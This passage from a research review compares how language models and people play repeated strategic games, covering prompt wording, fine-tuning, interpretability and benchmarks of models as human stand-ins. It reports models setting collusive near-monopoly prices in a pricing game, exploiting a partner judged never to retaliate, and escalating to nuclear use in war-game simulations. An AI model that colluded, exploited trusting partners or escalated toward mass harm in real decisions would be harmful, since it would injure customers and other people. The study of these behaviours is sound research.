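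The measure has six questions, each offering nine ways to allocate points between oneself and another person, such as 100 and 50, or 75 and 75. Researchers average the points a person keeps and the points they give, subtract 50 from each average, and convert the ratio of given to kept into an angle. Someone who keeps 80 points on average and gives 65 has a ratio of 15 to 30, or an angle of about 27 degrees. Angles above roughly 57 degrees count as altruistic, those between 22 and 57 as cooperative, those between −12 and 22 as individualistic, and those below −12 as competitive.

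The models then played the centipede game, a single game with up to six moves. Two players take turns either passing or taking 75% of a growing pot. Taking ends the game and leaves the rest to the other player. The first player can take 30 points immediately. After passing, they get only 20 if the second player takes, but can take 90 if the second player also passes. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in one version and share the pot equally in the other.

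This game, though not a repeated prisoner's dilemma, poses a similar choice between a certain gain now and a larger one later that depends on the other player. Backward induction predicts that the first player will take the certain gain on the first move in both versions of the game.

The researchers first recorded how likely eight models were to take at each move, with reasoning turned off. They then gave each model 56 profiles of people's answers from an earlier experiment and weighted the results by how common each profile was. On average, the profiles reduced the gap between the models' choices and people's by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the version that ends with an equal split.

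More generous profiles made models less likely to take at every move except one. In the version where passing at the last move leaves both players with nothing, more generous profiles made taking at that move slightly more likely. This is good evidence that the models were responding to the payoffs and hadn't simply learned that generous people pass.

Large gaps remained. In the version that ends with nothing, a player who chose at random came closer to people's behaviour than six of the eight models did. GPT-5.4 Mini was one of the two exceptions, and it also came closest to people's choices in the other version. But it scored below 23% on a comprehension test of the rules, so a model can match people's average choices without reliably understanding the game.

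### Training on one game and testing on others

Training changes the model itself, so the effects could carry over to games the model wasn't trained on. Lu and colleagues first tested GPT-4o without further training in a one-round sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They used six sets of payoffs. The table compares GPT-4o's average cooperation rates with those of 112 people from an earlier experiment.

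| Decision | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 30% | 97% |
| After the first player cooperates | 31% | 98% |
| After the first player defects | 6% | 2% |

Between 18% and 43% of people cooperated when moving first, depending on how much they stood to gain or lose, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94% and 100%. When told in the prompt that it was purely self-interested, GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate and did not respond consistently to the payoffs. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a single sentence about maximising points made GPT-4o defect. The effect of an instruction evidently depends on the rest of the prompt.

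Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, training each further on a small set of worked examples from the sequential prisoner's dilemma only. The examples for the self-interested version chose whatever maximised the player's own expected points. Those for the moral version gave equal weight to the player's own expected points and to what the player would earn if the other player used the same strategy, to reflect the question "what if everyone did this?"

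A self-interested player should sometimes cooperate in this game. The researchers' formula assumes that the second player cooperates 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator earns 80 points, mutual cooperation 65, mutual defection 25 and being exploited 20. A first player who cooperates then earns 0.28 × 65 + 0.72 × 20, or 32.6 points on average, and one who defects earns 31.05, so cooperating is better. If exploiting a cooperator instead earns 90 and being exploited earns 10, cooperating averages 25.4 points and defecting 32.15, so defecting is better. The training therefore teaches a small amount of foresight, because the right opening depends on how the other player will respond.

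Both versions also moved closer to their intended preferences in two other games, a trust game and an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both favoured saving the greatest number of people, but the self-interested version became less willing to buy a car programmed that way when its own family would be at risk.

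The most relevant test of transfer was a repeated pricing game between two sellers. The sellers earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other, so high prices correspond to mutual cooperation. With a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set prices close to the monopoly level. The self-interested version charged less and the moral version charged the least, though both stayed above the competitive price. With a prompt that emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it.

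Training reduced the prompt's influence but didn't remove it. The results also show that training a model to be moral doesn't necessarily make it cooperate more with the other player. Lower prices, for example, benefit customers but reduce the two sellers' profits.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its moves instead of giving it examples to copy. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, which Pal and colleagues summarise, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used it to train a small model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of moral reward. Deontological rewards depend on whether a move follows a moral rule, and utilitarian rewards depend on its consequences for everyone. The researchers examined whether this training could replace selfish strategies and carry over to other social dilemmas, and concluded that the approach was promising.

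Neither kind of reward is designed to teach a model when cooperating would earn it more points. If a utilitarian reward counts both players' points equally, mutual cooperation is worth 6 at the standard payoffs, exploitation 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is always the better move, even in a single round. A model that learned this perfectly would cooperate at every δ, however short the game was likely to be.

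### Which changes make models look further ahead?

As with reasoning, a change in prompt, settings or training suggests foresight if it raises cooperation when δ is high and lowers it when δ is low. If it raises cooperation in both cases, it has only made the model more generous.

Pal and colleagues varied both the goal and the chance of the game ending, but never together. They tested the nine goal sentences only in a game of "several rounds", and none of the sentences mentions later rounds. The strongest sentences probably make models less sensitive to the chance of the game ending, because a model that always cooperates or always defects plays the same way whatever that chance is.

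Higher stakes don't seem to increase foresight. Under most conditions in the ten-round games, the three larger models defected more in the last two rounds than earlier. The main exception Huynh and colleagues report is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which kept cooperating to the end when stakes were high. The small open models did not defect more toward the end at any stakes.

The best-supported way to change how a model plays is to tell it the chance of another round. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models cooperated less as that chance fell, but Claude Sonnet 4's play didn't change and GPT-4 defected throughout.

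Social chain-of-thought, the prompt that helped GPT-4 take turns, improved its coordination within a round, which doesn't require a model to value later ones.

*The Memory Curse* includes a direct instruction to think about the long term in its prompt. Such an instruction could easily work as a hint to cooperate, since most advice about long-term thinking in this game favours cooperation. Testing it only in long games can't separate this effect from foresight, because both would lead the model to cooperate. A test at δ = 0.25 could, because a model that was really thinking about its future points would defect there.

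Fine-tuning on expected payoffs may be more promising than any of these prompts, because it rewards cooperation only when the other player's likely response makes cooperating worthwhile. Lu and colleagues trained their models on games with just two moves. Adding repeated games with different values of δ to the training examples would test whether a model can learn to work out when future payoffs justify giving up an immediate gain.

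## Why do models play differently from people?

No single explanation covers all the models. Some seem to recall advice about a famous game, or to respond to the word "cooperate". Others work out what kind of opponent they face and act on it, which can produce defection that only looks short-sighted. A theory that models lack human limits explains the behavior of some of the newest models, but not of the many that cooperate more than people do. Models also gain nothing from points, so their goals have to come from the prompt or training.

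### Recalling a famous game

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma might repeat what it learned about the game in training instead of working from the payoffs. If so, changing the payoffs should hardly affect its play as long as the wording is familiar, but rewording the game could affect it a lot even if the payoffs stay the same.

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested this by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" in the payoffs. In the standard version, two prisoners serve one year each if both cooperate and three years each if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years. In the flipped version, two prisoners who both "defect" serve one year each, and one who "cooperates" while the other "defects" goes free at the partner's expense.

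A player who cooperates in the standard game should therefore choose "defect" in the flipped one. A model that chooses "cooperate" in both is responding to the word rather than the payoffs, so it betrays its partner in the flipped game.

GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, made the first-round choice 20 times in each version. The table shows how often they chose "defect", or the neutral letter that replaced it, first with standard payoffs and then with flipped ones.

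| Prompt | GPT-4o, no written reasoning | GPT-4o, written reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, no written reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Keeps only the words "cooperate" and "defect" | 0% → 70% | 0% → 35% | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% |
| Uses X and Y, with money instead of prison | 25% → 70% | 5% → 100% | 0% → 90% | 11% → 75% |

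GPT-4o followed the payoffs in 70% of its choices once the prompt stopped naming the game, up from 0%. This rise doesn't mean that it became less cooperative. When the prompt kept the familiar words, written reasoning halved the share from 14 choices out of 20 to 7, but this effect is uncertain because the numbers are so small. When the labels were neutral, written reasoning raised the share to 100%.

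Ong found that GPT-4o had recognised the unnamed game and filled in part of the usual payoffs from memory, writing that a lone defector goes free. Ong attributes its choice of "cooperate" to this error. But combined with the payoffs that GPT-4o read correctly, the error makes "defect" better whatever the partner does, and better for both players too. A remembered rule to start by cooperating fits the choice better, and both models cited such a rule, tit-for-tat, when the prompt named the game.

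### The pull of the word "cooperate"

Ong's neutral prompt changed both the story and the labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed the prompt step by step in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had copies of four open models play each other for 50 rounds, answering with a single word. The table shows cooperation rates.

| Model | Named game, "Cooperate" and "Defect" | Unnamed game, "Cooperate" and "Defect" | Unnamed game, "Circle" and "Square" |
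|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 51% | 72% |

The three larger models cooperated every time when the prompt named the game, told them to maximise their own payoff and even stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Changing only two labels ended this consistent cooperation. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Llama 3 8B did the opposite, defecting when the prompt named the game and much less often when it didn't.

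The researchers also estimated which answer Llama 3 8B favored at each of its 32 processing layers. It favored "Defect" for the first 24 layers, swung to 95% "Cooperate" near the end, and finished at 39% "Cooperate". The late swing appeared only when the prompt contained the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". The researchers could move the model's answer from certain defection to near-certain cooperation by adjusting a single internal quantity.

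Their own results contradict their further claim that the size of the final correction matches how much three of the models cooperate when they reason step by step. Llama 3 70B finished with the strongest leaning towards cooperation, at 82%, yet it defected almost every time when it reasoned. The evidence from inside the models therefore explains Llama 3 8B much better than the larger ones.

The wording of the prompt can't explain all the cooperation in this literature. Pal and colleagues called the moves L and R, and most of their models still opened with cooperation. A model might recognise the game from its payoffs, but *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* gives reasons to doubt that this is pure memorisation. Its models knew the literature on the game well, yet they had distinct styles of play and adapted to opponents as patterns emerged. Gemini 2.5 Flash also almost stopped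 cooperating when another round became unlikely. Its training data may have included that strategy, but it still had to apply it to the probability in the prompt. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a more direct check, which changes the payoffs so that following the well-known human result is no longer profitable.

### Missing human limits

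Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, looks for the cause in how people make decisions. Economists often model people's choices as the theoretical solution plus a correction. In the ultimatum game, for example, a responder should accept any positive offer under standard theory, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the pot. Teo attributes such corrections to people's limited ability to compute the full solution, which forces them to rely on shortcuts.

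A model's training data includes worked solutions to famous games, so the model can reproduce them without calculating. Its correction should therefore be close to zero. In an unfamiliar game, it would have to compute an answer and would make errors, but they should look different from human ones. Reasoning models do compute, but Teo argues that they are limited by computing budget and context length, which shouldn't produce human-like errors either.

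Teo thinks a model prompted to act like a person is retrieving examples of human behaviour, so such prompting doesn't refute this account. The account also fits the newer models that nearly always defect in single-round games. Teo cites a 2024 study by Kitadai and colleagues in which better reasoning moved models' play in the ultimatum game towards the theoretical solution and away from human results.

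Over-cooperation is a serious problem for this account. In Teo's own table of evidence, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37%. The theoretical solution is 0%, so the model was further from it than people were. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's larger models are even harder to explain, because they cooperated even though the equilibrium was in the prompt and they didn't need to retrieve it.

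Teo could reply that the standard solution depends on the game, and that cooperation can be an equilibrium in a repeated one. Tit-for-tat would then be a respectable answer for a model to recall. This reply doesn't cover single-round games, and it makes the account hard to test in repeated ones, because both cooperation and defection could count as retrieval.

Teo does propose some specific tests. In one, a model's previous move shouldn't influence its next one once the state of the game is taken into account. GPT-4o seems to fail this test, because the grim-trigger strategy it followed in Pal and colleagues' study depends on its own last move as well as its partner's. Another test rewords the same game in at least five ways. People's deviations from theory should stay stable across the versions, while a model's retrieved answers should vary. The effect of Circle and Square fits the prediction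 for models, but there were no human players for comparison.

Human memory limits are easier to study because researchers can control how much of the game a model sees. *The Memory Curse* found that a longer history can reduce cooperation, so a player that never forgets may cooperate less than people do. But Llama 4 Scout kept cooperating in the traveler's dilemma whether it saw two rounds or 80. Its stated reason with two rounds was that undercutting could bring punishment in the next round. With 80, it was that the long record of cooperation gave it no reason to change.

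### Keeping better track of the opponent

People and models may also draw different conclusions from the same history. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied this in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where a player can win consistently only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves. The study used data from 411 people who had played 300-round games against 15 simple programs. Four language models then played against the same programs under similar instructions.

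Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against programs that followed fixed patterns, mostly because the models found the patterns sooner. By the end of the games, people won at a similar rate to the models.

To find out what the players were doing differently, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short computer programs to improve their score. Programs scored higher if they were simple and accurately predicted a player's next move in games they hadn't been fitted to. For each kind of player, they then examined the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

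All these programs learned which moves had paid off and tried to predict the opponent, but they kept different records:

- The program for people counted how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors.
- The programs for the two Gemini models counted what the opponent tended to play after each of its own previous moves.
- The program for GPT-5.1 kept a larger record still, with 27 entries instead of Gemini's nine.

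The open model GPT-OSS 120B was the exception. Its program kept only a simple count, as the human program did, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

These programs describe behaviour and may not match how people or models reach their decisions. The human program describes an average player, so experts might play quite differently. A table in Singh and colleagues' paper contradicts the claim in their introduction that people noticed a change of strategy 24.5 rounds before models did.

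Players can't cooperate in rock-paper-scissors, since one player's win is the other's loss. In a prisoner's dilemma, tracking the opponent better could make a player more or less cooperative. It would help the player recognise tit-for-tat, which is worth cooperating with, but also a partner who never retaliates and is easy to exploit.

### Defecting after identifying a cooperator

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, from November 2026, followed this process in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model. The model played 50 games against each of five fixed opponents. The researchers cut off its written reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about its own next move. They used the probabilities it gave to the possible answers to measure its belief and its intention.

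The table shows the averages for games against an opponent that always cooperated.

| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the opponent always cooperates | 65% | 98% | 100% |
| Probability of defecting | 60% | 92% | 98% |

This defection is far-sighted if the belief is right, because an opponent who always cooperates will never retaliate. In one game, the model cooperated for the first seven rounds, whereas an impulsive player would have defected from the start. It then defected for the remaining 23 rounds and earned 136 points, compared with the 90 it would have earned by cooperating throughout.

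A short-sighted player would also defect against this opponent, so the model's play against tit-for-tat is better evidence. When the model correctly identified tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate. Its choice therefore depended on how it expected the partner to respond, which a player who ignored later rounds would have no reason to consider.

However, the model often failed to recognize tit-for-tat. Its average belief that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. After a run of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as permanent defection, and the model could see only the last ten rounds. It could have told the two apart by cooperating once, which would have lost it 1 point. Instead, its defections provoked retaliation, which it then treated as proof that the opponent was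 hostile.

Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. The probability it gave to the best move fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% afterwards. In 95% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier. Reasoning improved its choices against the other four opponents.

The researchers also used the model's inner layers to estimate which words it was close to producing. Words about punishment appeared more often in games against tit-for-tat and grim trigger than against opponents that always cooperated or always defected. In most rounds, the written reasoning didn't include these words. This suggests that the model considered retaliation without mentioning it, although the words were most common against an opponent that moved at random and so couldn't retaliate.

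The study didn't test whether changing the model's beliefs would change its choices, so it can't prove that the beliefs cause the choices. It also tested only one model, with a prompt that asked for the best action for its "long-run interest". Still, this model was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which almost always defected in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. Mistaken distrust now explains DeepSeek-R1's play at least as plausibly as short-sightedness does.

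### Playing for nothing

People in these experiments usually play for money. When Gao and Raffo copied a human experiment, they left out the conversion of points into money because models need no incentive to play. A model has no use for points, so any goal it pursues must come from its prompt or training.

A model can still pursue a goal consistently. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models a series of budgeting tasks with hypothetical payments. They scored how well each model's choices fitted the pursuit of a single goal, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.99, while the averages for people in comparable experiments range from 0.86 to 0.98. Giving the models a role, such as an occupation, changed their preferences in other games but not their consistency in these tasks. A prompt can therefore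 change a model's preferences without making its choices erratic. This fits Pal and colleagues' finding that a single sentence about the goal made some models defect.

A model that followed the prompt's goal would play the same way if every payoff were ten times larger. In the version of their payoff-scaling study accepted by the journal *Interface Focus*, Huynh and colleagues tested five newer models, multiplying the penalties by ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. None played consistently across these values. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%.

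In the same study, Qwen3 235B and Grok cooperated more when the prompt said "You are selfish" than when it said "You are cooperative". For Qwen3, the gap was 68 percentage points at most payoff sizes and 91 at the two smallest. The study doesn't establish why, but misreading penalties as rewards would produce this pattern. The cooperative option leads to a penalty of 10 or 2, and the other option to 6 or 0, so a selfish player who wanted the larger number would always cooperate. The Arabic and Chinese prompts encouraged this mistake with an instruction to maximise a reward, but two languages out of five can't account for a gap that large.

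### What training adds

When the prompt doesn't state a goal, the model's goal has to come from its training. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They gave each version the history of a game and compared the probabilities it assigned to the next move with what people had done.

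In repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemmas that 195 people played against GPT-4, untrained versions of models predicted people's moves better than trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the trained versions did better in 57 of 71. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this training teaches models how people think one should behave, which leaves out much of the retaliation and reciprocity that develop in repeated play. The win counts make the effect look larger than it is, because the typical improvement in correlation was only 0.04 to 0.11 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. The comparisons also tested how well models predict people's moves, not how they play themselves.

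The result also does not show that assistant training makes models more cooperative. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined Llama 3 8B before that training, its leaning towards "Cooperate" was stronger, and the final correction was missing. In that model, at least, the cooperative habit came from the original training text. This counts against Li and Shirado's suggestion that human feedback makes models generous, though the evidence comes from only one small model.

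### Which explanation fits which pattern?

| Pattern of play | Best explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating every time when the moves are "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not with neutral labels | A habit tied to the words | Shown mainly in older open models |
| Opening with cooperation under neutral labels, even when repeated cooperation can't pay | A recalled rule for repeated games | Nobody has traced it to the training text |
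| Defecting in single-round games | Retrieving or working out the standard solution | The two look the same from outside |
| Defecting against a partner who never retaliates, after several rounds | An accurate view of the opponent | Tested inside one small model |
| Defecting throughout a repeated game, as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did | Mistaken distrust or short-sightedness | Neither model has faced a partner it knew would reciprocate |
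| Switching to defection after one added sentence about points | A goal taken from the prompt | The sentence may also suggest that the game is competitive |
| Cooperating more when told to be selfish | Misreading penalties as rewards | Not tested directly |

Cooperation in a known last round remains the hardest pattern to explain. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o may have been following a recalled rule such as tit-for-tat, or they may not have detected that the game was about to end. Asking them in round ten, before they chose, how many rounds remained would help distinguish between these explanations.

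## Can models stand in for people in strategic simulations?

The best evidence that a language model can predict people's choices comes from games played only once. In repeated dilemmas, models sometimes match people's average cooperation, but they seldom react as people do when the rules change. A policy simulation has to reproduce that reaction because its purpose is to predict the effects of a new rule.

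### Four ways to match people

A model can resemble people in its average cooperation rate, in how that rate changes over the rounds, in how much individuals differ, or in how play responds to a changed rule. Resembling people in one of these ways doesn't guarantee resembling them in another. The six models in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* together matched people's cooperation rate at δ = 0.75 but, unlike people, cooperated just as much at δ = 0.5. Someone using these models to test whether longer contracts make suppliers more cooperative would have wrongly concluded that length makes no difference.

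### The strongest case for substitution

In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues had three small open models play 121 games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played in 2014. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 and mutual defection 5. Depending on the game, exploiting a cooperator paid from 5 to 15, and being exploited paid from 0 to 10. Only 25 of the 121 games are prisoner's dilemmas, and every game lasted a single round.

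The payoffs change from game to game, so the study tests how players respond to different incentives as well as how much they cooperate on average. The last column of the table shows how closely each set of cooperation rates rose and fell with people's across the 121 games, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Player or theory | Average cooperation | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – |
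| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 |
| Equilibrium prediction | 50% | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 |

Llama predicted people's choices better than equilibrium theory did. It also reproduced a quirk in the human data by cooperating most when being exploited paid at least as much as exploiting someone, so that a cooperator could never end up behind the other player. It did this without instructions to play as a particular kind of person. Qwen, by contrast, played much as equilibrium theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.93.

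The researchers had to adjust their method considerably to get this result. When they asked for a one-letter answer, Llama's choices looked almost random. The human-like pattern emerged after they told it to compare the payoffs step by step and had Qwen reject answers with faulty logic. They chose the prompt and filter versions that produced the most cooperation in games where cooperating was clearly sensible. People also cooperated most in these games, so the choice may have brought Llama closer to people, even though the researchers didn't fit it to the human data directly. This can't fully explain the result, because Mistral and Qwen went through the same procedure and ended up less like people.

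A fairer test would use games that nobody has played yet. Cera Palatsi and colleagues publicly registered Llama's predictions for 320 new payoff combinations, but had not tested these predictions against human play when they published the study.

Even if those predictions succeed, they will not be evidence about reciprocity or the value of future rounds. In early trials, the models often cooperated to influence later rounds, so the researchers revised the prompt to stress that the game had only one round. This change was right for copying a single-round experiment, but it removed the behaviour that a simulation of a lasting relationship would need to capture.

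### A similar crowd of different individuals

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested models in a repeated game copied from a large human experiment. Each player had several neighbours and made one choice per round that applied to all of them. For each neighbour, a player earned 7 points for mutual cooperation, 10 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 otherwise. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other was an irregular network of 604 players with two to 16 each. Neighbours stayed the same in some sessions and changed every round in others.

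Of nine open models, Llama 4 came closest to people's average on the grid, so the researchers used it for the main comparison. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. The table shows the average cooperation rate in each condition, with the standard deviation (how much individual players differed from that average) in brackets.

| Condition | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
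| Grid, same neighbours | 37% (17 points) | 29% (7 points) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29% (21 points) | 24% (5 points) |
| Irregular network, same neighbours | 41% (16 points) | 31% (15 points) |
| Irregular network, changing neighbours | 32% (21 points) | 36% (9 points) |

In three of the four conditions, Llama 4's players were much more alike than people were. When neighbours changed every round, people's average cooperation was about 8 points lower on both networks. Llama 4's was 5 points lower on the grid but 5 points higher on the irregular network. A planner relying on the irregular-network simulation would have got the direction of the effect wrong, although these averages seem to come from one run per condition.

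The players also differed in how their likelihood of cooperating depended on their own last move and the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. On the grid with fixed neighbours, Llama 4's cooperation rates after it had cooperated differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. After it had defected, its cooperation rate moved in the opposite direction to people's as the share of cooperating neighbours rose.

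A simulation can match people's average cooperation rate but get their behaviour wrong. Suppose half of a population plays tit-for-tat, the other half always defects, and players meet at random for a long game. After the first round, only pairs of two tit-for-tat players cooperate, and they make up a quarter of all pairs, so the cooperation rate is 25%. A simulation in which every player cooperates at random 25% of the time has the same average. Now suppose a new rule lets people see each other's records and choose their partners. The tit-for-tat players pair up, and cooperation doubles to 50%. In the simulation, cooperation stays at 25% because everyone has much the same record.

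Picking the best of several models makes an accidental match more likely. On the grid, Llama 4's average came within 8 points of people's. If the averages of nine models were scattered at random between 0% and 100%, the chance of at least one landing that close would be about four in five.

The researchers also replaced a fifth of Llama 4's players with programs that chose at random, since some people in the original experiment may have done so. This made the spread of individual cooperation rates more realistic in some conditions and reduced the 39-point error to 25 points. Adding random players can make a simulated population look more varied, but it doesn't make the other players respond to their neighbours as people do.

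Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues concluded that a model that matches people's average behavior may be enough to forecast a group outcome under nearly the same conditions, but not to design an intervention. Gao and Raffo reached a similar conclusion with small models, none of which matched people in both cooperation rate and response to changing partners.

### Twelve models outside the human range

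The broadest check of this kind is SILICA, a set of tests that Raad Bin Tareaf introduced in August 2026 in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a model play ten rounds with the standard payoffs. Bin Tareaf ran 30 games for each of 11 open models and 11 games for a twelfth, R1-Distill. The human baseline is a cooperation rate between 20% and 50%, taken from Mengel's review of earlier experiments.

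| Cooperation rate | Players |
|---|---|
| 100% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3 8B |
| 94–95% | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B |
| 83–85% | Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3 14B |
| 73% | R1-Distill 7B |
| 42% | A simple learning program |
| 7% | Qwen1.5 7B |
| 0% | Qwen3 4B |

None of the twelve models fell inside the human range. Only three showed the decline over the rounds that is typical of people, which Bin Tareaf defined as a drop of more than 10 percentage points. Six of the others made the same choice in essentially every round, so their rates had no room to fall.

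The range is a rough benchmark because it combines experiments with different payoffs and rules. In two experiments discussed earlier, people who kept the same partner cooperated 55% and 56% of the time, so they would also have fallen outside the range. Still, nine of the twelve models cooperated at least 83% of the time, far more than those people.

The learning program, known as a Roth–Erev learner, repeats a move more often the more points that move has earned. Its cooperation rate falls within the human range, but this is weak evidence that it plays like people. A player who tossed a coin every round would cooperate 50% of the time, at the edge of that range. A program that starts by choosing at random and learns slowly could easily finish ten rounds at 42% without resembling people in any other way. The result counts more against the language models than in favor of the learner, because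 it shows how little was needed to land inside the range.

### When the order of the options changes the answer

Bin Tareaf then changed details of the prompt that don't affect the rules. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3 14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 14B's rate fell to about 27%, which is within the human range. A researcher who happened to list the actions in that order could have reported that the model cooperates about as much as people do.

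Asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation rate from 100% to about 1%. Researchers often add this request to improve answers, and may not think of it as part of the experiment.

Presenting the same information differently usually had no significant effect. In the three SILICA games with enough runs for statistical tests (the repeated dilemma, a public goods game and a game about agreeing on a name), these changes had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content or set-up, such as a selfish persona or a shorter memory, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

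SILICA also includes versions in which the familiar behaviour no longer earns the most. In one version of the repeated game, cooperating earned more in every round whatever the partner did. Qwen3 32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final rounds, although it had nothing to gain. The most natural explanation is that it had learned from its training text that players defect at the end. Three of the ten models with enough data defected in the last round of this version.

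The ultimatum game gave a clearer measure of how models respond to a new incentive. Responders normally get nothing if they reject an offer, but in the altered version they got 40 points, so they should have rejected anything lower. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained for reasoning, did this consistently. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to the one people typically use in the ordinary game. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points when rejecting it would have earned 40. Asking models whether they recognised a game did not help predict which of them would respond to the new payoffs.

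SILICA tests the kind of rule change that policymakers might want to simulate by letting players in a public goods game pay to punish free-riders. People tend to contribute more when they have this option, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, in one case by 53% of the amount each player could contribute. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. In the ordinary game, eight of eleven models started with contributions close to people's, so a test of opening moves alone would have missed this difference.

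Bin Tareaf concludes that simulations with these models can suggest hypotheses but can't yet support claims about people. The study tested only models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, and ran the dilemma for only ten rounds. The strongest models of 2026 might do better. R1-Distill's success in the ultimatum game suggests that reasoning helps a model respond to new payoffs, but its cooperation rate in the repeated dilemma was still well above the human range.

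### A nuclear crisis without human players

Some researchers already use frontier models to simulate decisions with much higher stakes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. Payne compares the set-up to a repeated prisoner's dilemma because both sides move at the same time and can see what happened in earlier turns.

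Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and the opponent could not know that this was an accident.

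The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's moves. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a scenario had a deadline. Its median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, on a scale that ends at 1,000. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. This resembles endgame defection, since restraint has less value when few turns are left. But the deadline scenarios also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 had opened with cooperation in almost every game against students, and a researcher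 who saw only that result would have had no reason to expect this behaviour.

Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The study compared the models with theories of strategy and with history, but it had no human players, so we don't know whether people would also have used nuclear weapons, refused to concede or escalated before a deadline in this game. They might well have, because the scoring rewards escalation and people playing a game know that nobody will die. Having people play the same 21 crises would help separate the effect of the game from the effect of the models.

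*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with human experts in a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. Older models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the prompt asked them to act out a discussion between players or just state what the team would do.

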